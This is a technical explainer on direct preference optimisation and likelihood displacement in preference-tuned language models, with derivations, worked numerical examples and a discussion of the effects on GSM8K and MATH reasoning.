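# Reward over-optimisation and likelihood displacement in preference-tuned language models, and their effect on mathematical reasoning

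## What is preference tuning, and how does direct preference optimisation work?

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a large language model, in which the model learns from comparisons between answers. Each comparison, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt and two answers. A judge, which may be a person or another language model, marks the better one as the chosen answer and the worse one as the rejected answer. Developers use preference tuning to make chatbots more helpful and less harmful. They also use it to improve skills such as mathematics, where the chosen answer can be a correct solution and the rejected answer a wrong one.

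Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which a group at Stanford University published in 2023, is a popular method of preference tuning because it is simple. It also has an odd side effect called likelihood displacement, in which the chosen answers often become less probable during training. Reward over-optimisation, an older problem that affects every kind of preference tuning, means optimising an imperfect measure of quality so far that true quality stops improving or gets worse. Whether either problem harms a model's mathematical reasoning is a separate question, and asking it properly requires some technical background.

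### How a language model scores an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns those scores into probabilities that sum to one. To write an answer, the computer picks a token from this distribution, appends it and repeats. The same calculation works on an answer that somebody else wrote. In the notation of Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

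$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $\theta$ is its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the answer. The answer has $|y|$ tokens, $y_k$ is the $k$-th of them, and $y_{<k}$ is the answer tokens before it.

Products like this shrink quickly as answers get longer. A 200-token solution in which every token has probability 0.9 has a probability of about seven in ten billion. Researchers therefore work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. Here the sum is 200 times the natural logarithm of 0.9, or about −21. A log-probability is never above zero, and a drop of 1 makes the answer about 2.7 times less probable. Longer answers tend to have lower log-probabilities because they have more terms. The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, so any probability that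 one answer loses must go to others.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect good answers and train the model directly to raise their log-probability. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) began training OpenAI's InstructGPT models this way, with about 13,000 prompts and answers written by hired labellers. But good demonstrations are laborious to write, and they contain no examples of what to avoid. Judging which of two answers is better is often easier than writing an ideal one.

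### From comparisons to a reward

To learn from such judgements, one needs an assumption about how they relate to quality. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, the reward, and that the probability of a judge preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the difference:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

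Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins about 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 to the reward of every answer changes no predictions. The model is a simplification. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of the field, that it cannot represent circular preferences, with A over B, B over C and C over A, although human preferences are sometimes circular.

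In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network called the reward model learns to estimate $r$. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the data, where $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, then trained on every pair in each ranking. In one check, their reward models predicted the preferences of the labellers who had supplied the training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time.

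Reinforcement learning comes next. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (typically proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. With an imperfect scorer, this can go too far and produce answers that score well without being good. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

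The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over prompts and over answers that the model $\pi$ writes. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the language model, usually from the end of SFT. KL divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference model. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the trained model's own answers, and it equals zero only when the two models give every answer the same probability. The positive constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty at every token to limit over-optimisation of the reward model.

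### Deriving the DPO loss

RLHF works, but it is cumbersome because it needs several large networks and the language model must keep generating new answers throughout training. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed with a little algebra that neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning is necessary.

Begin with the KL-penalised objective above. For any reward function, the model that maximises it has an exact form:

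$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The term $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ over all possible answers, and it makes the probabilities sum to one. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation, and for each prompt the result rearranges into $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

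So the best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A smaller $\beta$ strengthens this effect. One extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds against a rival by 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1, and by about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. The formula is of little direct use because computing $Z(x)$ would require summing over every possible answer, which is infeasible.

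The next step is to turn the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward $Z(x)$ is still there, but it depends on the prompt alone and is therefore the same for both answers in a pair. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards. Put this expression into it and $Z(x)$ cancels:

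$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

What remains is to replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and to choose the parameters that make the recorded judgements in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ as probable as possible. That is the DPO loss:

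$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \text{where}\quad \hat r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The average is now over the preference pairs in $\mathcal{D}$. The loss has the same form as the reward-model loss, with a log ratio of probabilities in place of the reward. $\hat r(y)$ is the implicit reward of an answer $y$. It is positive if training has made the answer more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if less probable. The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected answer.

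Training normally starts with $\pi_\theta$ equal to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so both implicit rewards and the margin between them are zero, and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 5 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 5, the margin rises to 1 and the loss falls to 0.31, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues.

Training changes the parameters in small gradient steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss. Each DPO step combines a push to raise the log-probability of the chosen answer with a push to lower that of the rejected answer, called the negative gradient. Both pushes are scaled by the same weight, $\sigma(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w))$, which is large when the model ranks the rejected answer above the chosen one and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows.

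In RLHF, the KL penalty is an explicit term that restrains the model at every training step, whereas in DPO it is implicit in $\beta$ and the reference model. Raheja and Pochhi note that DPO's derivation guarantees the constraint at the optimum but not earlier in training.

Preference pairs can be on-policy, with answers sampled from the model about to be trained, or off-policy, with answers from another source. The derivation of DPO fits on-policy pairs best. For off-policy pairs, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning the model on the chosen answers, so that the reference model resembles the source of those answers. This fine-tuning also raises the probability of the chosen answers before DPO begins.

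In an early test of summarising Reddit posts, judged by GPT-4, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, and the DPO paper left open whether a slight decline in performance late in one experiment was due to over-optimisation.

### Other methods that train on a margin

DPO soon had many relatives. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, put several of them into one formula: compute the margin $z$, then apply a convex function to it. DPO uses $-\log\sigma(z)$, which keeps falling however large the margin gets. Three relatives recur in the research on likelihood displacement:

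- Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues proposed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, uses the squared loss $(z-1)^2$, so that the margin has a fixed target and overshooting it costs as much as falling short.
- Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), which Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) adapted to human preferences in *SLiC-HF*, uses a hinge loss that stops pushing once the margin is wide enough; their version compares plain log-probabilities without a reference model, and adds an SFT term.
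- SimPO, from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), drops the reference model too, scores each answer by its average log-probability per token, and requires the chosen answer to lead by a set amount.

IPO uses a fixed target because DPO can drift too far from the reference model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) recounts the argument that a separately trained reward model limits this drift, and that without one, DPO may produce a model that gives one answer with near certainty. SimPO addresses a mismatch between DPO's training objective and how the model generates text. DPO's implicit reward compares the model with its reference, but the model writes answers without using the reference. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training, the chosen answer had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs.

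### Two tests of mathematical reasoning

Much of the evidence on mathematics comes from two sets of problems. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced the first, GSM8K, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. It has about 8,500 grade-school word problems, of which roughly 1,000 form the test set. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the question is how many each person gets. Four batches of 24 make 96 cookies, and 96 divided by 16 is 6.

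Only the final 6 counts towards the score, so a solution can pass with faulty reasoning. Even so, when Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters to give the answer without writing out the steps, its accuracy dropped from 20.6% to 5.2%.

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a harder benchmark, MATH. It contains 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 5,000 of them for testing, across seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. Scoring is again based only on the final answer, which must match the correct one, ignoring trivial differences such as 0.5 and 1/2.

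MATH and GSM8K are now much too easy to challenge the best models. In 2021, the best model Hendrycks and colleagues tested scored 6.9% on MATH, and Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated that plain fine-tuning would need a model with 10^16 parameters to reach 80% on GSM8K. *TinyGSM* (2023) reported that small models had passed 80%, and newer datasets of the kind *CrowdMath* (2026) describes draw on research-level mathematics. The older tests are still useful for comparing the same model before and after preference tuning.

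### Likelihood displacement

Preference tuning can lower the loss and widen the margin between chosen and rejected answers, as intended, while making the chosen answers less probable than they were at the start. The questions are why this happens and whether it makes a model worse at solving mathematical problems.

Razin and colleagues give the phenomenon a formal definition. Let $\theta_{\mathrm{init}}$ and $\theta_{\mathrm{fin}}$ be the parameters before and after training on a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ with a preference loss $\mathcal{L}$, and suppose that training did reduce the loss, so that $\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\mathrm{fin}}) < \mathcal{L}(\theta_{\mathrm{init}})$. Likelihood displacement occurred if the average log-probability of the chosen answers fell:

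$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{fin}}}(y_w \mid x) \;<\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{init}}}(y_w \mid x)$$

The same inequality for a single pair defines displacement for that pair. Displacement is consistent with the DPO loss, which, according to *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), optimises a relative margin and does not directly constrain either probability. The effect is not rare. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers in connection with it, and in September 2026 *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still called it a critical issue for methods of this kind.

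Displacement is not always harmful. When the chosen answer loses probability, other answers gain it, and Razin and colleagues classify cases by which answers gain. Displacement is benign if those answers are as good as the chosen one, for example because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse, such as answers with the opposite meaning. For Beth's cookies, a shift towards a differently worded solution that also ends in 6 would be benign, and a shift towards solutions that don't convert dozens into cookies would be catastrophic.

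The definition of likelihood displacement covers only the texts in the dataset, but a mathematics problem has many correct solutions. The solution in the dataset can become less probable while correct solutions as a group become more probable, in which case accuracy may well rise. A fall in the log-probability of chosen answers therefore doesn't by itself show that accuracy has fallen. Even when both fall in the same training run, only a further experiment can show that the first fall caused the second.

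## How can training that favours an answer make that answer less likely?

DPO trains a model to prefer the chosen answer to the rejected one, but its loss does not require the chosen answer to become more probable. The same parameters produce both answers, so an update that makes the rejected answer less likely can also make the chosen answer less likely.

### The loss fixes only the margin

Suppose a model starts with a log-probability of −20 for the chosen answer and −21 for the rejected one. The reference model is a copy of it, β is 0.1, and the loss is 0.693. After some training, the log-probabilities fall to −25 for the chosen answer and −40 for the rejected one. The implicit rewards are now 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.1 × (−19) = −1.9 for the rejected one, which gives a margin of 1.4. The loss has dropped to about 0.22, even though the chosen answer is now e⁵, or about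 148, times less likely than it was.

Very different outcomes give exactly the same loss:

| Outcome | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −20 | −21 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Both fall | −25 | −40 | 1.4 | 0.220 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | −15 | −30 | 1.4 | 0.220 |
| Both rise | −4 | −19 | 1.4 | 0.220 |

As with Bradley-Terry rewards, adding the same number to the log-probabilities of both answers does not change the DPO loss. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, proved a stronger version. If a model minimises the DPO loss, it still does so after the probabilities of all the dataset's answers to a given prompt are multiplied by the same factor and the remaining probability is spread in any way over answers outside the dataset. The preference data therefore don't determine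 how much probability the chosen answers keep or which unseen answers get the rest.

This shows that the loss allows the chosen answer's probability to fall, but not why training would lower it, since the row in which it rises is just as good by the same measure. The explanation has to come from how gradient steps change the two probabilities.

### Gradient entanglement

The gradient of an answer's log-probability is a long list of numbers, one for each parameter of the model. Each number is the rate at which the log-probability would change if that parameter increased slightly. Write $g_w$ for the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability and $g_l$ for that of the rejected answer. A DPO step on a single pair changes the parameters by

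$$\Delta\theta = C\,(g_w - g_l), \qquad C = \eta\,\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. For a small step, the change in any log-probability is approximately the inner product of its own gradient with $\Delta\theta$, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, applied this first-order approximation to both answers:

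$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx C\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx C\,\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

The squared norm $\|g_w\|^2$, which is the sum of the squares of the entries of $g_w$, measures how much the upward push on the chosen answer raises that answer's likelihood. The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ measures how much the push against the rejected answer also lowers the likelihood of the chosen one. It is large and positive when the same parameter changes would make both answers more likely. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling gradient entanglement.

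Subtracting one line from the other gives the change in the gap between the two log-probabilities, $C\,\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. To first order, then, a step on a pair never narrows its margin. What happens to each answer depends on the size of the inner product:

| Inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Below both squared norms | Rises | Falls |
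| Above $\|g_w\|^2$, below $\|g_l\|^2$ | Falls | Falls further |
| Above $\|g_l\|^2$, below $\|g_w\|^2$ | Rises further | Rises |

The chosen answer cannot fall while the rejected one rises, because an inner product never exceeds the larger of the two squared norms.

Suppose the squared norms are 4 for the chosen answer and 9 for the rejected one, and the inner product is 5. The chosen log-probability then changes in proportion to 4 − 5 = −1, and the rejected one in proportion to 5 − 9 = −4. Both fall, and the gap between them grows by 3. If the inner product were 3, the chosen log-probability would rise by 1 and the rejected one would fall by 6. Since $C$ multiplies both changes, a smaller β or step size would reduce the chosen answer's fall in the first case on this step, but would not turn it into a rise.

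Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected answer's gradient often had the larger norm, which is the condition for both answers to become less likely. The relative size of the two gradients can also change during training. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives a similar condition for probabilities instead of log-probabilities. In its experiment, the chosen answer's log-probability rose slowly before declining, while the rejected answer's fell throughout.

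Other margin-based losses give the two pushes different weights, $d_w$ for the chosen answer and $d_l$ for the rejected one, whereas DPO weights them equally. The chosen answer rises if the inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ is below $(d_w/d_l)\,\|g_w\|^2$, and the rejected answer falls if it is below $(d_l/d_w)\,\|g_l\|^2$. In the example with squared norms 4 and 9 and inner product 5, the chosen answer rises while the rejected one falls only if $d_w/d_l$ is between 1.25 and 1.8. DPO's ratio of 1 is too low for the chosen answer to rise, and above 1.8 the rejected answer rises too. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this range the disentanglement band. It narrows as the directions of the two gradients become more similar, and vanishes when they are perfectly aligned.

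### Tests on summaries of Reddit posts

To test whether real training follows this pattern, Yuan and colleagues trained two openly available chat models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, on TL;DR, a dataset of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They used DPO and a range of related methods, and tracked log-probabilities on held-out pairs.

DPO made both the chosen and the rejected answers less probable, and it lowered the rejected ones more. SimPO and IPO lowered the average log-probability per token for both. The chosen answers became more probable under losses with an added term for them, including SLiC and DPO-Positive (DPOP), a DPO variant that penalises a drop in the chosen answer's probability. This fits the formula, since such a term increases $d_w$ and doesn't change $d_l$. SPPO, which gives each answer its own target instead of comparing the two, made the chosen answers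 more probable and the rejected ones less probable.

The conditions correctly predict whether the curves rise or fall, but not by how much. Yuan and colleagues also measured probabilities here, not the quality of the summaries, so the experiment helps explain why chosen answers become less likely but does not show whether this does any harm.

### Why shared tokens make the problem worse

Entanglement is mild when the two answers have nothing in common. Suppose each answer is a single token, "Positive" or "Negative". Softmax makes all token probabilities sum to one, so raising one tends to lower the other. Yuan and colleagues calculated the effect for a simplified model in which only the last layer is trained and $M$ tokens are equally likely at the start. The inner product of the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities is then $-\|h\|^2/M$, where $h$ is the network's internal representation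 of the text so far, and both squared norms are $\|h\|^2(M-1)/M$. The inner product is negative and therefore smaller than both squared norms, so training makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

Suppose two solutions to a word problem differ in one number and continue with identical words. The model gives the next word a probability of 0.9 after the right number and 0.6 after the wrong one. For simplicity, assume there are only two possible words and both solutions act on the same pair of scores. The gradient for the word is (0.1, −0.1) in the chosen solution and (0.4, −0.4) in the rejected one, because a softmax gradient shrinks as a token's probability approaches 1. Subtracting the second from the first gives (−0.3, 0.3), so the update lowers the word's score. The word's log-probability falls by 0.06 times the step size in the chosen solution and by 0.24 times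 the step size in the rejected one. It falls even in the chosen solution because the upward push was weak, as the model already gave the word a high probability there, and the rejected solution pushed the same scores down more strongly.

Yuan and colleagues proved a general version for answers that differ in one token. The training updates cancel on the identical text before that token, so its probability doesn't change. The chosen answer gains probability at the differing token but loses it at every later token, and the total loss grows with the length of the shared ending. The proof treats the token scores as the parameters. It also assumes that the model gives the shared words at least as high a probability after the chosen beginning as after the rejected one, an assumption that the paper introducing DPOP had already made.

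A small experiment bore out most of this. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, to label the sentiment of tweets, and then ran DPO with the true label as the chosen answer and the opposite label as the rejected one. They varied how much text followed the label:

- When the answers were single tokens, the chosen answer's log-probability rose.
- When the word "sentiment" followed the label, the chosen answer's log-probability fell.
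- When "sentiment based on my judgement" followed, it fell further.

The two gradients were more similar when the shared ending was longer. Compared token by token, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for some identical tokens were almost the same.

In both experiments with shared endings, the measured inner products were small enough that the chosen answer should have become more likely, but it became less likely. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation may have been too inaccurate. Other pairs in the dataset may instead have affected the result, which a formula for a single pair cannot account for.

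### Two proposals for loosening the coupling

Yuan and colleagues outlined two algorithms on the basis of this analysis, without testing either.

*Normalized Preference Optimization* divides each gradient by its own norm before subtracting. In the example above, the norms are 2 and 3, so the chosen answer changes by 4/2 − 5/3, a rise of about 0.33, and the rejected one by 5/2 − 9/3, a fall of 0.5. To first order, the chosen answer rises and the rejected one falls for any pair whose gradients are not perfectly aligned. *Sparse Preference Optimization* addresses the shared tokens by learning a mask that selects the tokens that distinguish the two answers. It computes the margin from those tokens alone and adds a penalty for each one included.

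Chen and colleagues later tested a method with the same target as the normalised version. The method, reward calibration, rescales the two pushes during training to keep $d_w/d_l$ near $\|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. Across several losses and models of up to 7 billion parameters, training with this method more often lowered the likelihood of the rejected answer while preserving that of the chosen one, usually after a short initial period. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because adjusting the theory's key ratio changed the outcome in the predicted direction.

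Calibration did very little for mathematics. When Chen and colleagues added it to DPO on Mistral 7B, accuracy went from 37.6% to 38.2% on GSM8K and from 2.9% to 2.7% on MATH, both within the statistical error. Models trained with most of the other losses they tried without calibration also scored between 36% and 38% on GSM8K, so plain DPO had probably done little harm to mathematical performance that calibration could repair.

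### Does DPO push harder on the rejected answer?

Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, looked for the cause in the shape of the loss. Let $x_1$ be the chosen answer's probability divided by its probability under the reference model, and $x_2$ the same ratio for the rejected answer. Write $s$ for the weight $\sigma(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w))$ that scales both pushes in a DPO step. The loss for one pair and its derivatives are then

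$$\mathcal{L} = \log\big(1 + (x_2/x_1)^\beta\big), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_1} = -\frac{\beta s}{x_1}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_2} = \frac{\beta s}{x_2}$$

The loss's derivative with respect to the chosen answer's ratio, $x_1$, is $x_2/x_1$ times the size of its derivative with respect to the rejected answer's ratio, $x_2$. At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is equally sensitive to each. Once the chosen answer's ratio is higher, for example when $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, the loss is four times as sensitive to the rejected answer's ratio. Feng and colleagues conclude that DPO lowers the probability of rejected answers faster than it raises that of chosen ones, so a model learns to avoid rejected answers more readily than it learns to write chosen ones.

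The calculus is right, but training changes the model's parameters rather than adjusting the two probabilities directly and independently. A parameter change alters $x_1$ by $x_1$ times the change in the log-probability, and this factor of $x_1$ cancels the $1/x_1$ in the derivative. The same happens with $x_2$. DPO's two pushes therefore have equal weight when measured in log-probabilities, as in the entanglement formulas.

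The asymmetry also cannot produce likelihood displacement by itself. The derivative of the loss with respect to $x_1$ is always negative, so gradient descent on $x_1$ always raises the chosen answer's likelihood, however slowly. Feng and colleagues, who ran no experiments, add informally that the updates for the two answers partly cancel when the answers are similar, which is a step towards gradient entanglement.

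Another asymmetry, which doesn't depend on the choice of units, is that the chosen answer's log-probability can't rise above zero, while the rejected answer's can fall without limit. A chosen answer that starts at −20 can gain at most 20, which adds no more than 2 to the margin when β is 0.1. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) makes the related point that the loss is lowest when the rejected answer's probability is close to zero, whatever the probability of the chosen answer. Very large margins must therefore come mostly from making rejected answers less likely, and entanglement determines how this affects the chosen ones.

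### An account based on win rates

A chosen answer might also become less likely because it isn't very good. Kim and colleagues compare each answer's true winning probability with its model-implied winning probability. The true probability is the average chance that a judge prefers the answer to those it is compared with in the dataset. The implied probability is the same average, calculated from the model's implicit rewards with the Bradley-Terry formula. According to their theorem, a DPO step makes an answer more likely if the true probability is higher than the implied one and less likely if it is lower, and the size of the change is proportional to the gap.

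At the start of training all implicit rewards are zero, so the model's implied win rate is 50% for every answer. An answer with a true win rate of 80% should become more likely until the model's estimate reaches 80%. An answer that wins only 40% of its comparisons should become less likely, even though it is the chosen answer in some pairs. On this view, some displacement occurs because the model learns that an answer chosen over a weak alternative is still mediocre.

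This is only a partial explanation. In many datasets each answer appears in only one pair, so the chosen answer has won all of its recorded comparisons. The model's estimate of that win rate is always below 100%, so the version of the theorem for recorded data implies that every chosen answer should become more likely.

Kim and colleagues checked this with 64 prompts and answers from GPT-4o. When they took one gradient step on a single pair, the chosen answer became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and the likelihood of an unrelated answer barely changed. But a paraphrase of the chosen answer, which was not in the data, also became more likely. When they took one step on the whole batch, many of the chosen answers became less likely. The researchers attribute this to similarities in meaning, which let an update for one pair affect others.

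The mismatch arises because the proof includes the effect of an answer's own gradient on that answer but leaves out the effects of all other gradients. In the notation above, it keeps $\|g_w\|^2$ and drops $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$. In a language model, answers missing from the data can also change, although the proof implies that they never do, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) similarly argues that DPO has no mechanism for raising a good answer that the dataset doesn't cover. If both answers in a pair lose probability, answers outside the pair must gain it, often ones the model already favoured (the squeezing effect).

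### Some decline is expected after fine-tuning

*From r to Q* (2024) argues that chosen answers should become less likely if developers follow the standard recipe. Sample answers from the reference model and average the log ratio between the trained model and the reference:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big) \le 0$$

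A KL divergence is never negative, so any change in the model's probabilities makes the reference model's own answers less likely on average. The standard recipe begins with SFT on the chosen answers, which makes the reference model's own answers resemble them, so the chosen answers should become less likely too.

The identity is exact for samples from the reference model but only approximate for a dataset's chosen answers, because SFT never teaches the model to imitate their source perfectly. It doesn't explain a large fall in likelihood when the model has moved only a little. It also can't be the whole explanation, because in Yuan and colleagues' experiments with Reddit summaries, the chosen answers became less likely even though there was no fine-tuning before DPO.

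### Do the accounts conflict?

Most of the disagreement is about which terms to keep. Applying the first-order approximation to a batch of pairs gives, for any answer $y$,

$$\Delta\log\pi(y) \approx \eta\beta\sum_i c_i\,\big\langle \nabla\log\pi(y),\; g_w^{(i)} - g_l^{(i)}\big\rangle$$

up to a constant factor, where $i$ runs over the pairs and $c_i$ is the DPO weight of each. Keeping only the pair that contains $y$ gives the entanglement formula. Keeping every pair, but setting the inner products between different answers to zero, gives the win-rate rule.

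The two accounts conflict on whether different answers have unrelated gradients, and the measurements suggest that the gradients are entangled. Chen and colleagues found that the gradients of chosen and rejected answers typically had a positive inner product, and the batch test by Kim and colleagues went against their simplification. The same test also shows that the single-pair formula is incomplete, because a chosen answer can become more likely when the model trains on its pair alone but less likely when it trains on the full batch. This may be what happened with GPT-2, where "positive" was the chosen label for some tweets and the rejected label for others.

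The gradient-based accounts all describe one small step, but a training run has thousands. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) measured whether each half of the DPO update moved a model towards the answers it would give at the end of training. First-order estimates matched the actual changes from single steps almost perfectly, but over a whole run the roles of the two halves could reverse. On prompts from outside the training dataset, the upward push on chosen answers at first moved the model towards its final answers, while the negative gradient moved it away. Later in training, it was the negative gradient that moved the model towards those answers. The inner products at the start of a run therefore predict the final probabilities poorly.

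## What did the Smaug work find, and how does its loss function differ?

In February 2024, Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues reported likelihood displacement in the paper *Smaug* and proposed a loss function to prevent it, DPO-Positive (DPOP). According to Yuan and colleagues, they found that chosen answers lost probability during DPO when the two answers in each pair had a small edit distance. Edit distance is the smallest number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. The normalised version adjusts for length, so one changed token counts for less in a long answer than in a short one.

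Mathematics has many such pairs. Oh, Choi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* that a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem often share symbols, intermediate calculations and partial derivations. They credit Pal and colleagues with observing that log-probabilities fall when DPO trains on mathematical reasoning, and with reporting that performance collapses if DPO training goes on for long enough. The fall in log-probabilities is not necessarily the cause of the collapse.

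Oh and colleagues also found that the two halves of the training update opposed each other much more strongly on MATH than on a set of chat preferences or a set of film reviews. On MATH, the gradients of incorrect solutions were consistently larger than those of correct ones, the imbalance that makes both answers lose probability. This supports the idea that mathematics is unusually vulnerable, but the MATH solutions were also longer than the other texts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of shared tokens.

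### A pair that differs in one token

Suppose the chosen answer is "2 + 2 = 4 apples in the basket", the rejected answer is "2 + 2 = 5 apples in the basket", and each number, sign and word is a single token. The edit distance is 1. Before training, the model gives "4" a probability of 0.9 and "5" a probability of 0.1. It gives each later word a probability of 0.9 after the right number and 0.6 after the wrong one. As in the earlier example of a shared word, each position has only two possible tokens, and both answers affect the same scores.

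One small DPO step then changes the log-probabilities as follows, in multiples of the step size:

| Part of the answer | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| "2 + 2 =" | 0 | 0 |
| "4" or "5" | +0.20 | −1.80 |
| Each of the four shared words | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Whole answer | −0.04 | −2.76 |

The two pushes cancel on the shared prefix. At the number, the update favours "4", as intended, but "4" was already likely and gains only 0.20. Four shared words are enough to erase that gain. With three, the chosen answer would still have had a small net gain.

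This result requires text after the number. Yuan and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that if two answers differ only in their last token, training makes the chosen token more likely at that position. The bare pair "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5" therefore doesn't produce the effect in this simple model. In a real network, the guarantee covers only the last token, because changes to shared parameters can still affect the probabilities of earlier tokens.

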